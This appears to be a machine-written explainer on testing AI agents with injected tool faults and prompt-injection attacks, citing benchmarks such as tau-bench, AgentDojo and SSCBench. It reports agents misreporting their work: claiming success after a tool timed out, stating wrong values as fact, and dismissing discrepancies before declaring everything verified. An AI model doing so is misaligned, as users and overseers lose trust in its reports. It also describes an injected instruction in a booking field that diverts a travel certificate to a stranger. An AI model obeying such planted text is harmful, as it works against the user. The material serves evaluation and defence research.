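# Failure injection and overfitting in adaptive adversarial evaluation of AI agents

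## How AI agents are tested for faults and attacks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage email, write code and make payments. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot might, an agent that goes wrong can cancel a booking or send money to a stranger, so developers and outside researchers test agents under bad conditions as well as good ones.

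Developers test AI agents for faults and attacks in two main ways. In fault injection, which engineers used on ordinary software long before language models existed, the tester deliberately breaks a tool and watches how the agent copes. In adversarial evaluation, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make the agent act against its user. The evaluation is adaptive if the tester revises the attacks after seeing how the agent responds. Both methods can lead to overfitting, a common problem in machine learning, in which an agent gets better at the tests its developers used but not at handling new faults or attacks.

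### The agent loop

For their research in *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built an airline agent that changes flight bookings. A customer might ask it to move her flight from Monday to Tuesday. The agent already has the airline's policy document, which forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets and requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking.

The model first outputs a tool call, `get_reservation_details`, with the reservation number as its argument. The software around the model runs the call and adds the returned record to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. The model then calls `search_direct_flight` for Tuesday, reads the list of flights, asks the customer to confirm one, and calls `update_reservation_flights`. When the tool returns a confirmation, the agent tells the customer that her flight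 has changed.

The same loop has a compact notation, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, set out. At step $t$ the model's context is

$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1})$$

where $s$ is the operator's standing instructions, $t_u$ is the user's task, the $a$ terms are the agent's earlier actions and the $o$ terms are everything the tools have returned so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on $H_t$, so the same request can lead to different runs on different occasions. The formula also shows where the security trouble starts. The airline's policy, the customer's request and the contents of a database record all reach the model as parts of one input, and nothing in that input forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the record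 as mere information.

### Faults and attacks

If `update_reservation_flights` times out, the agent receives an error message instead of a confirmation. It should check whether the change went through, retry if it did not, and tell the customer if it cannot complete the task.

A tool may return "success" while the database still holds the Monday flight. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this failure as its motivating example, suppressing the update but leaving the acknowledgement in place. The agent gets no error message, so unless it rereads the reservation, it will tell the customer that the reservation was updated, and she will go to the airport on the wrong day. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents notice failures that return a plausible but wrong result much less often than those that produce an explicit error.

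Suppose that in a third run every tool works, but someone outside the airline has written an instruction in the reservation's free-text remarks field telling the agent to issue a travel certificate to a different account. If the model follows it, the agent uses a legitimate tool for a stranger's benefit. If the agent also changes the flight, the customer has no reason to suspect anything.

This last case is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user and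 the software that runs the agent as trusted, but not the content that tools return, since an adversary may have written any of it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, where the user is the adversary, but here the user is innocent and still wants her flight changed.

The timeout and the false success are faults, meaning that no one chose them to do harm. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs common tool faults with ordinary causes, such as a spike in response times for a timeout, an inconsistent cache for stale data, and a mismatch of software versions for a changed data format. A fault that a tester introduces under controlled conditions is an injected fault. Confusingly, "injection" is also used for attacks. A prompt injection comes from an adversary or a tester acting as one, while an injected fault involves no adversary, even though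 the tester introduces it deliberately.

The same symptom can come from a fault or an attack. A wrong price in a flight record could come from a stale cache or from a person who wants the customer to overpay. For testing, the important difference is that faults do not respond to the agent. A cache does not return stale data more often because the agent has started checking for it, so a tester can estimate how often a fault occurs in normal operation and inject it at about that rate. An attacker looks for the agent's weakest point and rewrites any message that fails. Such attacks have no stable base rate, and an average over randomly chosen attacks can badly understate what a determined person would achieve.

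### How testers score a case

A clean run, with neither fault nor attack, raises one question: did the agent complete the task? An attacked run raises two, and testers score them separately. For attacked case $i$, let $A_i = 1$ if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and $U_i = 1$ if it completes the user's task, with 0 otherwise. For clean task $j$, let $C_j = 1$ if the agent completes it. With $N$ attacked cases and $M$ clean tasks, the three usual scores are

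$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i \qquad \text{clean utility} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} C_j$$

Suppose that in the airline example, the agent is attacked in 200 conversations, gives away a certificate in 20 of them, and makes the right flight change in 120. The ASR is 10% and the utility under attack is 60%. If the agent also handles 40 of 50 clean requests correctly, its clean utility is 80%. In at least 60 of the attacked conversations, the agent neither gave away a certificate nor made the right flight change, a failure that the ASR alone doesn't measure.

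An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so the ASR should be read alongside the other two scores. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models. Command-R+ had the lowest ASR, 0.95%, but it solved only 25.44% of tasks with no attack present. GPT-4o solved 69.00% of those tasks and had an ASR of 47.69%. The researchers' explanation is that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works on them. However, Claude 3 Opus solved nearly as many of the attack-free tasks as GPT-4o, 66.61%, with an ASR of only 11.29%.

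A low ASR can be just as misleading when it results from a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a separate classifier that scanned each tool output and stopped the agent if it detected an injection. The ASR fell to about 8%, but the classifier's many false alarms stopped the agent during legitimate tasks, and utility under attack fell from 50.01% to 21.14%.

An agent's utility under attack can drop even when it resists the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite data that the task needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's crucial details, so no agent could complete the task.

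Researchers also count successes differently, so attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable, and an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven attack templates on each of 130 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, and counts a pairing as a success for the attacker if any of the seven works. If each template worked on 5% of the pairings, and never on the same ones, the ASR would be 35%. Repeating an attack can also raise the ASR. CAISI measured an average ASR of 57% when it tried five attacker goals once each, and 80% when it attempted each attack 25 times.

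### τ-bench and AgentDojo

Many experiments in this field build on one of two environments. The first is τ-bench, the source of the airline agent, which was developed by the company Sierra. It has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The airline tasks use databases of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and any changes the agent makes to them persist through the conversation. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that specifies who the customer is and what they want.

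Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one final state of the database is correct. A run passes if the database ends in that state and the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed. The check is quick and needs no human judge, but an agent can pass it after breaking the airline's policy by changing the flight without first asking for the customer's consent. If an injected fault blocks the update for the whole conversation, an agent that spotted the problem and told the customer the truth will still fail, because the database will be wrong at the end. Researchers who add faults to τ-bench therefore have to examine the transcript too.

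Because results vary between runs, τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Six successes in eight runs give an average of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%. An attacker, by contrast, needs to succeed only once in many attempts. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user as well as the agent can call tools.

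The original τ-bench includes neither faults nor attackers. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, focuses on attacks. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and stored data, and pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace. The counts from the 2024 paper are as follows.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Attacked cases |
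|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each test case, the software identifies the tools the user's task requires and places the attack text in data those tools will return, so that the agent is likely to come across it. Separate pieces of code then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal, mostly by inspecting the stored data. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

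The 629 cases are less varied than a reader might expect from the total, because they recombine 97 requests with 27 goals, and the main comparison of models used only one template for the attack text. That template presents the attacker's goal as something the user wants done first. The choice of template greatly affects the success rate, which ranged from 3.66% to 57.7% across four templates in a separate comparison on GPT-4o.

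The suite has also changed since 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, made its own version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which fixed bugs, dropped some poor tasks and added attacker goals that involve stealing large amounts of data. Most of the fixes and the new data-theft goals went back into the original. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) accordingly counts more than 900 cases, and two papers that report results "on AgentDojo" may have used different versions of the suite.

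### Fixed tests and changing tests

A fixed test lets anyone compare two agents, since both face the same cases. But once the cases are public, developers can train on them, adjust a filter until it catches them, or keep whichever defence scores best. Ma and colleagues argue that a defence can do well on AgentDojo's stock attacks by detecting superficial features of their wording. Real attackers can use different wording. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded at least once against each model.

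The obvious remedy for overfitting to a test is to keep changing it, and Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new tasks, attacks and defences. But even modest changes can make results hard to compare. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation with later versions of the tasks and its own code for running the agent, measured an attack success rate of 31.4% for the same GPT-4o model that had scored 47.69% in the original, although the model's success on tasks without attacks barely changed. Inspect Evals gives no reason for the gap, but since the model was the same, the difference must come from the test or the way it was run.

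An agent can learn a fixed test, but changing the test makes results hard to compare over time. If an agent's attack success rate (ASR) was 3% on last year's attacks and is 5% on this year's, the agent may have become weaker or the attacks may have become stronger, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

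## What an injected fault is and how agents respond to it

Fault injection, the simpler of the two kinds of test, uses a standard distinction from the study of computer dependability between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause of a problem, such as a bug or a damaged memory chip. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside it. In the airline example, a bug in a cache is a fault, the out-of-date fare that reaches the agent's context is an error, and charging the customer the wrong price is a failure.

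This chain can stop early. If nobody looks up the fare, the bug does nothing, and if the agent checks the fare again before charging the customer, the error does no harm. The chain can also continue from one system to the next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool's failure as an external fault for the agent, so the failure that ends the tool's chain is also the fault that starts the agent's.

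Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured how often a fault leads to failure in teams of agents that send each other messages. In 15,882 runs, they made a message disappear, arrive late or arrive with wrong or missing content. The fault had a recorded effect on the team's later work in 89.4% of all runs, and 80.2% of all runs ended in failure. In 1,457 runs, the team completed the task despite the effect.

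Zhou and colleagues trace fault injection from early tools that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory to later ones that lost, delayed or corrupted messages in distributed software. Netflix later used a set of programs called the Simian Army to cause failures in its live service and test whether the service would keep running. Engineers call this practice chaos engineering.

A conventional program that cannot reach its database usually crashes or shows an error message, so the tester can see that something went wrong. An agent may instead make up the missing data and finish the task without reporting the failure. The tester therefore has to compare what the agent told the user with what its tools returned, as well as check that the agent kept running.

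### Choosing which faults to inject

A fault model describes the faults a tester will inject. Its main parameters are where a fault enters, what kind it is, how long it lasts and how often it occurs.

Most testers put the fault in a tool's reply, or in the protocol that carries the reply to the agent. AgentChaos, a toolkit from the 2026 paper of the same name by Tan, Sun and colleagues, instead alters the language model's output before it reaches the rest of the agent's software. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Where the fault is affects the agent's chances of recovery, because an intact model can detect a broken tool, but a model with damaged weights has to detect its own mistakes.

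The common kinds of fault look like this in the airline example:

| Kind of fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Delay | The right fare, a minute late |
| Crash | An error message, or no reply at all |
| Truncation | The first three flights from a list of ten |
| Malformed output | A word where the fare should be a number |
| Well-formed but wrong value | Last week's fare, in the usual format |
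| Suppressed write | Confirmation of a flight change that the database never made |

The suppressed write is the false success from SSCBench.

A permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs it, a transient fault passes on its own, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. AgentChaos adds a burst, in which the first three calls fail and later ones work, as happens when a service limits how many requests it accepts. Retrying works for a transient fault but wastes time on a permanent one. In the runs that Iannillo and colleagues examined closely, agents treated every failure as transient. One agent that was locked out of a tool kept retrying with small variations until it ran out of turns, even though it noted in its reasoning that this might be a permission problem.

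For the rate, a tester can set a probability $p$ that any one tool call suffers a fault. If faults strike independently, the chance that an agent meets at least one in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The medium setting in *ReliabilityBench* injects a fault into each tool call with probability $p = 0.175$, so an agent that needs five calls has a 62% chance of meeting at least one fault. Even a low fault rate per call can therefore make a fault likely in a long task.

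Testers also disagree widely about how common each kind of fault should be relative to the others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven kinds, and nine in ten of its faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, all of which the agent can see are errors. The medium setting in *ReliabilityBench* gives only half its weight to such faults and the other half to incomplete, out-of-date or reformatted data. An agent that handles error messages well but trusts every other response would look much better on the first mix than on the second.

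Iannillo and colleagues tried to settle the mix with data. They studied software that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. From 1,774 public repositories they collected the discussion threads in which people report problems and propose changes, and after filtering they had 57,240. GPT-4o sorted each thread by kind of failure and persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand to check the sorting. Most threads did not describe a failure, which left 13,824 with a usable label. Each combination of kind and persistence then received the weight

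$$w = \frac{\text{threads reporting that combination}}{13{,}824}$$

Permanent explicit errors had 9,075 threads and received a weight of 65.6%. All explicit errors, permanent or not, made up 71.2% of the mix. Wrong or malformed results without an error message made up 19.1%, and delays and hangs made up 9.7%.

These weights show how often people report each kind of fault, which can differ from how often it occurs, because few people start a discussion about a connection that dropped for a second. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, which is probably too many, so Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile. The data also don't show how often an ordinary tool call fails, so they can guide the choice of faults but not the overall rate.

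### One injection, step by step

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench for comparing two runs that differ in a single tool reply. In one example, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B has to check a cron expression, a line of text that tells a computer when to run a recurring job. It has a tool for this, `validate_cron`.

1. The agent does the task with working tools. It calls `validate_cron`, receives a verdict and reports it correctly. The workbench stores every tool reply.
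2. The tester chooses one call and one fault, in this case a timeout on the call to `validate_cron`.
3. The agent starts the same task again. The workbench gives it the stored replies, except that the chosen call now times out. If the agent makes calls that it did not make before, these go to the real tools.
4. The workbench finds the point at which the two runs diverge and applies fixed rules to the agent's behaviour. Here the agent claimed success although it had never received a verdict, so the run fails.
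5. The tester adds a possible fix, such as an automatic retry, and repeats the run with the identical timeout. The retry obtains the verdict, and the run passes.

If the model is consistent, any difference between the runs must come from the fault. Mazumder and Lia checked the model's consistency by rerunning 36 scenarios, and each had the same pass or fail result as before.

The tester must also confirm that the fault took effect. Iannillo and colleagues logged every fault their software injected and found that 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition had not received one. In 26 of these, the software had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. In the other 29, the agent had not called a tool. One of these agents had a unit-conversion tool but did all the conversions from memory. The language model that graded the runs gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and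 1.2 for tool use. Without the log, this run would have looked like an impressive recovery from a fault.

Faults cut the average task score by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% excluding the 55 runs that received none. Neither figure is clearly the right one. The runs without faults are not a random sample, because agents are more likely to skip the tools on tasks they can do without them. But an agent that needs fewer tools is also less exposed to broken ones.

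In the log, the mix of faults that agents met also differed from the one Iannillo and colleagues had specified. Intermittent faults had 8% of the weight but accounted for only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired. A permanent fault, once selected, fires on every later call, while an intermittent one often never fires because half the runs made no more than two tool calls. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about intermittent faults.

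The injection software could itself disturb the agent. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task with the software passing replies through unchanged, and without it. They found no significant difference in scores after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Silent and loud faults

A loud fault produces an explicit error or no reply, while a silent fault produces what looks like a normal reply. Several other experiments support Kraishan's finding that agents notice silent faults less often, but whether silent faults do more harm depends on how harm is defined.

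Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Four types count as attacks here because they plant hostile instructions or false claims in a tool's output or description. The other eight are ordinary faults, four loud and four silent. Five agents together passed 184 of 200 runs with the loud faults (timeouts, error messages, refused permissions and changed data formats) and 95 of 200 with the silent ones (replies that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or wrongly empty). The best agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 39 of 40 loud scenarios and 29 of 40 silent ones.

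In one silent scenario, the user asks for the current population of India, and the tool returns the figure from the 2011 census. The tool's reply includes the year, so all five agents had the information needed to catch the fault. Three presented the old figure as current, and the other two gave a figure for 2024.

An agent can pass a loud scenario just by reporting the error, so these pass rates measure whether agents notice and report a fault, not whether they finish the task. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the silent scenarios themselves, and they advise readers to treat the result as a hypothesis.

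In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) looked at the final answers instead. He gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a tip, and injected one of five faults throughout each run. He ran each combination three times, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per fault.

| Injected fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timed out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
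| Slow tool | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Tool that never replies | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

The tool that never replied spoiled the most runs, but nearly all of those ended in a visible timeout. Slightly wrong results led to 24 wrong answers that a user would have had no reason to doubt. (The paper's text gives 26, but its table of outcomes adds up to 24.) Garbled results did less damage, apparently because the agents recognised them as nonsense and worked out the answer themselves. Similarly, in every run that ended correctly despite an unresponsive tool, the model had never called that tool. Agents can succeed this way only on tasks easy enough to do without the tool, which excludes tasks such as changing a flight booking.

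AgentChaos has 65 fault configurations. Of these, 48 combine one of six kinds of fault with one of two targets and one of four patterns of persistence. The rest are eight compound faults and nine faults tied to particular positions. Truncated model output did more damage than crashes, because the agent systems detected and retried crashes but passed the shortened text along as if it were complete. Truncation was also hard to diagnose afterwards, with an accuracy of 4.3%. To study diagnosis, researchers need runs in which the true fault is known. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) supplies 275 of them, with verified labels for ten fault types and matching runs without faults.

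In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 20.7% of failures came without any immediate signal, rising to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. In nearly four in five failures overall, the agent team failed despite a signal. An agent that notices a lost message still has to find the information somewhere else.

Silent faults are therefore more likely to leave a user believing a wrong answer. The evidence doesn't show that they always reduce task completion more than loud faults do, since a loud fault that lasts can stop the work.

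Damage to the model itself can be loud or silent too. Rubey and colleagues picked one weight at random for each faulted run and flipped two bits in it. Memory in modern graphics processors can correct one flipped bit, but not two. Their 6,814 runs covered 218 tasks and included more than 2,400 with undamaged models. In the loudest cases, the model repeated a single token until it hit its output limit, and no agent recovered from that. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model, usually by comparing the call with the tool's specification or by noticing that the intended change had not happened. The published results don't include the rate of malformed calls for undamaged models, so some of these may be ordinary mistakes.

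On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model produced 51.3% more text on average. A tester who measured only accuracy would miss most of this effect. Other damaged models stayed fluent and issued valid commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a payment.

Rubey and colleagues also ran the attacks in AgentDojo against damaged models. On average, damage changed the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. They then tested the whole suite on one damaged copy of Qwen3.6-27B on which an attack had already succeeded. Its attack success rate was 43.0%, compared with 31.0% for the undamaged model. In the Slack environment, the rates were 92.0% and 57.0%. The damaged copy completed slightly more of the users' tasks, so an ordinary test of its abilities would not have revealed a problem. Rubey and colleagues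 chose this copy because it had already failed once, so the result shows that such damage is possible but not that it is common.

### Model size and system design

Iannillo and colleagues tested whether larger models cope better with faults by comparing two models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They ran each model in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, with faults, without faults and without the injection software. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

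To compare the models fairly, they divided each run's score with faults by the score for the same task without them:

$$r = \frac{\text{score with faults}}{\text{score without faults}}$$

The larger model's $r$ was only 0.009 lower, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to 0.37 for the difference, so the experiment found no benefit from size but does not rule one out. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. Half of that gap was there without faults, and the rest could be due to chance. The larger model also encountered more faults, averaging 4.6 per run compared with 3.9.

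Other comparisons gave mixed results. In Iannillo's earlier experiment, o3 answered 78.7% of runs correctly and the smallest of the three models 54.7%, but o3 did better largely because it could solve the tasks without tools. In *ReliabilityBench*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored within one percentage point of each other overall, although GPT-4o cost 82 times as much to run. Among the agents that Mazumder and Lia tested, the one based on DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105 scenarios and the one based on Llama 3.3 70B passed 77. This difference suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone because the two models also differ in age and training.

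How agents are connected seems to matter more than which language model they use, at least when several work together. Zhou and colleagues compared flat teams of agents with hierarchical teams and sequential ones, which pass work down a line. Under faults, the flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks and the other two about 3%. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the message that carried evidence to the final decision-maker, because in a flat team that agent could often get the evidence by another route. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed cases, while switching to a different language model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another fault-injection study of agent teams, likewise found that stronger models are not uniformly more robust, and that designs that loop back to revise their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that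 made linear designs collapse.

AgentChaos's project page goes further and claims that the order of agent systems from most to least robust is identical under all four language models tested. Its own figures for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, don't bear this out. They give the average fall in the share of problems solved, in percentage points:

| Language model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
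|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed 1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed pipeline, loses the most performance with every model. The ranking of the other three systems depends on the model. EvoMAC, for example, is the most robust system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second least robust with each of the other models. The figures support the weaker claim that a fragile design remains fragile with all of these models.

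### Self-reflection, retries and training

*ReliabilityBench* compares two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the reply. A Reflexion agent does the same but also reviews its failures before it tries again, which should help if agents fail because they don't consider what went wrong.

The benchmark measures an agent's reliability as $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts when the tester rewords the request to degree $\varepsilon$ and injects faults at intensity $\lambda$. Aayush Gupta, who created the benchmark, ran 20 tasks twice under each combination of settings. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, reliability over two attempts fell from 96.9% with neither rewording nor faults to 84.0% with both.

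ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met (81%), and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retries work better, but the samples are too small to be sure. Even if we treat every fault as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 points in ReAct's. The results are weak evidence that self-reflection hurts recovery, and they give no reason to think it helps.

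The comparison of fault types in the same benchmark has a similar problem. Agents passed 93.75% of runs when the only fault was a rate limit and 98.75% when it was a timeout. Each type had 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

A simple retry had a much clearer effect in Mazumder and Lia's tests of the Llama agent. With retries, the agent passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, all ten server-error scenarios instead of five, and all ten refused-permission scenarios instead of three. The last result is suspicious, because retrying rarely fixes a refused permission. The retries worked here because the injected fault affected only one call, so the second attempt received the normal reply, but they would not have helped against a permanent fault.

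Retries did not help with silent faults, because an automatic retry starts in response to an error and an old census figure doesn't produce one. The agent passed four of the ten scenarios with out-of-date data without retries and three with them, and no other fix that Mazumder and Lia tried raised the number above four. Combining fixes could also make the agent do worse than it did with one fix. It passed six timeout scenarios with all the fixes switched on, compared with ten with retries alone.

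Developers can also fine-tune a model on runs in which an injected fault made a tool fail and the agent recovered. It is then hard to tell whether the model has learned to check its tools in general or has only memorised the remedy for each fault it saw. To find out, the tester has to leave whole kinds of fault out of the training data and see whether the agent handles those. Testing it on new tools that fail in the same ways isn't enough, because the memorised remedies would still work.

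The results for retries give some reason to doubt that it would. To catch an out-of-date figure, the agent has to compare its date with the user's question, and to catch a contradiction, it has to remember what another tool returned earlier. Practice with timeouts teaches neither skill. Training could also make the agent distrust correct replies, so the tester should measure clean utility before and after.

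## What a fault-injection test can and cannot prove

Suppose the airline's tool confirms a flight change that the database never made, and the agent tells the customer that she is flying on Tuesday. The fault has clearly reached the customer. It is tempting to conclude that the agent also ignored evidence that the change had failed, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The fault took effect, and the false reply reached the agent.
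2. Something the agent could see refuted the reply.
3. The agent saw the refutation before it first used the false information.
4. The agent relied on the false information anyway.

A tester can't check any of the four from a plain failure rate, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. The tester can use an injection log to confirm that the fault took effect, and read the transcripts to count how often agents relied on the false value. Neither step shows whether the agent had any evidence against the value at the time.

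Injected faults often have no effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. One type of fault, which removes part of a tool's result, was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, sometimes because the result had only one row. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of all runs assigned to this fault. If all of those answers came from runs where the fault changed the result, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

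An agent may have no evidence that a tool's reply is false. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, the tool returns half the rows of a table, and the agent adds them up, reporting total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling agents never to make up a value reduced wrong assertions across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with incomplete results, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed the missing data.

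Sometimes the evidence available to an agent supports a false conclusion. In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, but only after a test write had succeeded in the moment before the fault returned. These agents were overconfident, but they had not ignored a failed check.

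Agents sometimes see a problem and dismiss it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three runs in which an agent checked its own work, found a discrepancy and blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its test code. The agent then reported that it had verified every requirement. In all three runs, the grader failed the item that the agent had dismissed.

### How SSCBench tracks the evidence

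He and his colleagues built SSCBench to check the four premises in each run. Every fault gives the agent a false value $v'$ for some fact $f$, while the database holds the true value $v$. A dependent use of $f$ is any message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on $f$, whether or not the agent gets the fact right. The agent adopts the fault if at least one dependent use treats $v'$ as true. Looking up a suspicious value to check it doesn't count as adoption.

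An observation is valid counterevidence only if it meets five conditions:

- **Authority:** its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false value.
- **Entity:** it concerns the same reservation, order or other object.
- **Scope:** it concerns the same state or request. A reservation record from before the attempted change cannot show that the change failed.
- **Independence:** the injected fault did not alter it to agree with $v'$.
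- **Sufficiency:** together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict $v'$.

Anything that only the tester knows is excluded, and so are the agent's own assertions.

He and colleagues then record four steps in each run. $T_F$ is the step at which the false value reaches the agent, and $T_E$ is the step at which the counterevidence is complete in the agent's context. $T_S$ is the first dependent use after the fault, and $T_U$ is the first use that relies on the false value. The evidence is timely if $T_E < T_S$, late if it arrives after $T_S$, and absent if it never arrives. $T_S$ is the main reference point because it also exists in runs where the agent uses the fact correctly, so the same rule can classify every run.

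A fair test must also give the agent a chance to find the evidence. SSCBench therefore includes a case only if it has what He and colleagues call pre-use revealability:

$$T_E(\rho) < T_S(\rho) < \infty \quad \text{for at least one } \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is a possible continuation of the run after the agent receives the fault, and $T_E(\rho)$ and $T_S(\rho)$ are the two times in that run. The formula requires at least one continuation in which the agent, using only its normal tools and the information in its context, finds the counterevidence before it uses the fact. He and colleagues recorded such a continuation for every case. These recordings prove that an agent could have found the evidence in time, but not that any particular agent did.

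SSCBench applies four kinds of fault, which He and colleagues call operators, to τ-bench's retail and airline tasks:

| Operator | What it does | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves the return flight to an earlier date | The outbound date in the same reply, because nobody can return before leaving |
| PaySource | Changes the category of a payment method | The payment identifier in the same reply, if the agent knows which category it belongs to |
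| ItemOption | Replaces an option of an ordered item | The product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered |
| WriteEffect | Suppresses a reservation update but confirms it | A later reading of the reservation |

Each operator has 30 cases. He and colleagues tested five models and gave each model only the cases it had first solved without a fault. Three models attempted each of their cases three times and the other two attempted each of theirs once, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs. The fault took effect in all but two of those runs. The main results use only the first attempt at each case.

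With ReturnDate and PaySource, the evidence arrived in the same reply as the false value, so it was always timely. Agents adopted the wrong return date in all 149 runs and the wrong payment category in 89 of 150. These runs satisfy all four premises and show that agents often act on information that their own context contradicts, although the agents may never have noticed this.

Of 91 runs with ItemOption, 40 had timely evidence, 49 had late evidence and two had none. After excluding some control cases, He and colleagues found that agents adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs with timely evidence and 32 of 33 with late evidence.

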